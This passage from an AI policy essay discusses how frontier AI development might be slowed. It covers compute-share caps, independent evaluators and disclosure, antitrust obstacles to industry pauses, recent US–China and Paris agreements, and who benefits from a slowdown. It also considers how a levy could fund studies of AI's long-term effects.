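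Another option is to limit the share of computing power a company spends on research to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular disclosures that an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year. This approach partly avoids Kaplan's objection, which concerns single training runs. He still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research as a whole.

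Deciding which work counts towards a cap on capabilities activities is difficult. Making a model follow instructions, for example, can improve both its safety and its sales. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work towards the cap than let companies avoid it by relabelling their research.

### Verifying compliance

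Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to having them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

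Rivals may not believe an evaluator's results even if the evaluator had good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states the main conclusions about risk, but much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from it had several plausible interpretations. If an evaluator reported a breach with similar redactions, the accused company could dispute the finding and its rivals could not check who was right.

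Companies keep secrets for commercial reasons, so a company that is more open gives up some commercial advantage. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic published its own figures less than two weeks later, which suggests that one company's disclosure can make it easier for another to follow.

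Detecting a developer that has not joined an agreement is harder. At typical efficiency, about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If that is enough for a frontier model, inspectors would have to monitor far more than the few largest data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply points out that Anthropic said the figures applied to "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more computing power.

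### Competition law

Competing companies generally can't legally agree to limit what they sell or when they release it. In the United States, wanting to protect the public is not a sufficient defence. An engineers' association banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978.

Regulators also have reason to be suspicious of agreements about technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. That agreement held back a technology that would have protected people's health. An agreement to delay dangerous AI models could protect people, but the companies would profit from either kind of agreement, and a regulator would have to tell them apart.

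Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A pause that Altman negotiated privately with his rivals would be among the legally riskiest forms. Companies are safer if each decides alone, and Kaplan says developers could adopt Pachocki's limits individually. But if they discussed the limits beforehand, a court might still find that they had agreed to them. The surest solution is for a law to set the limit, because companies that obey a law have not made a deal with each other. Congress could also exempt a supervised agreement. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a legal defence for some voluntary agreements that the government has approved.

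### What governments have agreed

No government has agreed to limit the pace of AI development. In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. It also reports China's statement that the two countries should keep AI under human control. A hotline could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and if governments later agree to a limit, they could use it to report breaches.

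Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). It also includes no response to breaches. The United States, China, Google and Meta, which are among the most important competitors, did not sign.

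Binding rules have limited support in the United States. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the employees' statement and called for "clear, mandatory rules" (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). But Trump told foreign leaders in November that his government opposed any form of robust regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

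### Who gains from a slowdown

When Amodei proposed slowing down, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. A freeze on new releases would keep the best model in the lead, and its developer would keep earning the extra revenue that comes with that lead until the freeze ended.

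How much a leader gains from a limit depends on the type of limit. The leader stays ahead if all developers may improve by the same amount each year, but the others can catch up if the limit is a fixed level of ability. A cap on the share of computing power spent on research still lets the company with the most chips do the most research. These differences are a good reason for a government or another neutral body to choose the limit, but not a reason to reject every limit. Anthropic's delay in November applied only to itself.

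Countries outside an agreement could also use the time to get ahead. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-week pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a one-year pause could use up all of it. They might slow down somewhat without new American models to learn from. Even so, this is a strong objection to a long pause without China.

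Progress can also build up unseen during a pause. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep finding better methods under a limit on pretraining and could use them all once the limit ended. That would be particularly bad for assessing long-term effects, because schools and employers would face one large change instead of several smaller ones.

### What a pause would have to pay for

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for useful safety research. That may be true of research on loss of control, but not of research on slow effects. Researchers could have used extra time in 2023 to measure what pupils and junior staff could do before most of them used chatbots, which nobody can measure now.

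A pause produces such evidence only if someone pays for the research. In the earlier example, recruiting junior programmers and measuring their skills took three months, so a six-week pause would cover half the preparation. A year without new models would cover the whole follow-up if the researchers had finished preparing by the first day. It would also let them study the effects of one version. But a developer can slow its research, as Larsen and Dean propose, and still change its products every few weeks. To let researchers study one version, an agreement would have to keep that version available and stop developers from changing it.

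Developers could pay for the studies through a levy. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would have raised $17 million from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 million over a year at that rate. If following one person for a year cost $2,000, the annual sum would cover 34,000 people. An independent body should choose the researchers, and developers should have to provide usage data from participants who consent.

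An agreement to slow down should end on a fixed date or once researchers have collected specified data. If it ended only when their study produced favourable results, the leading company would benefit from delays and its rivals would have a reason to rush the study.

Even a well-funded pause would not create a comparison group, because people would keep using the models they already had. When the pause ended, public bodies could partly solve this problem by introducing new tools to schools or hospitals in random order, as in the staggered rollout for trainee doctors. However, most people in the places that waited would still be using the old tools.
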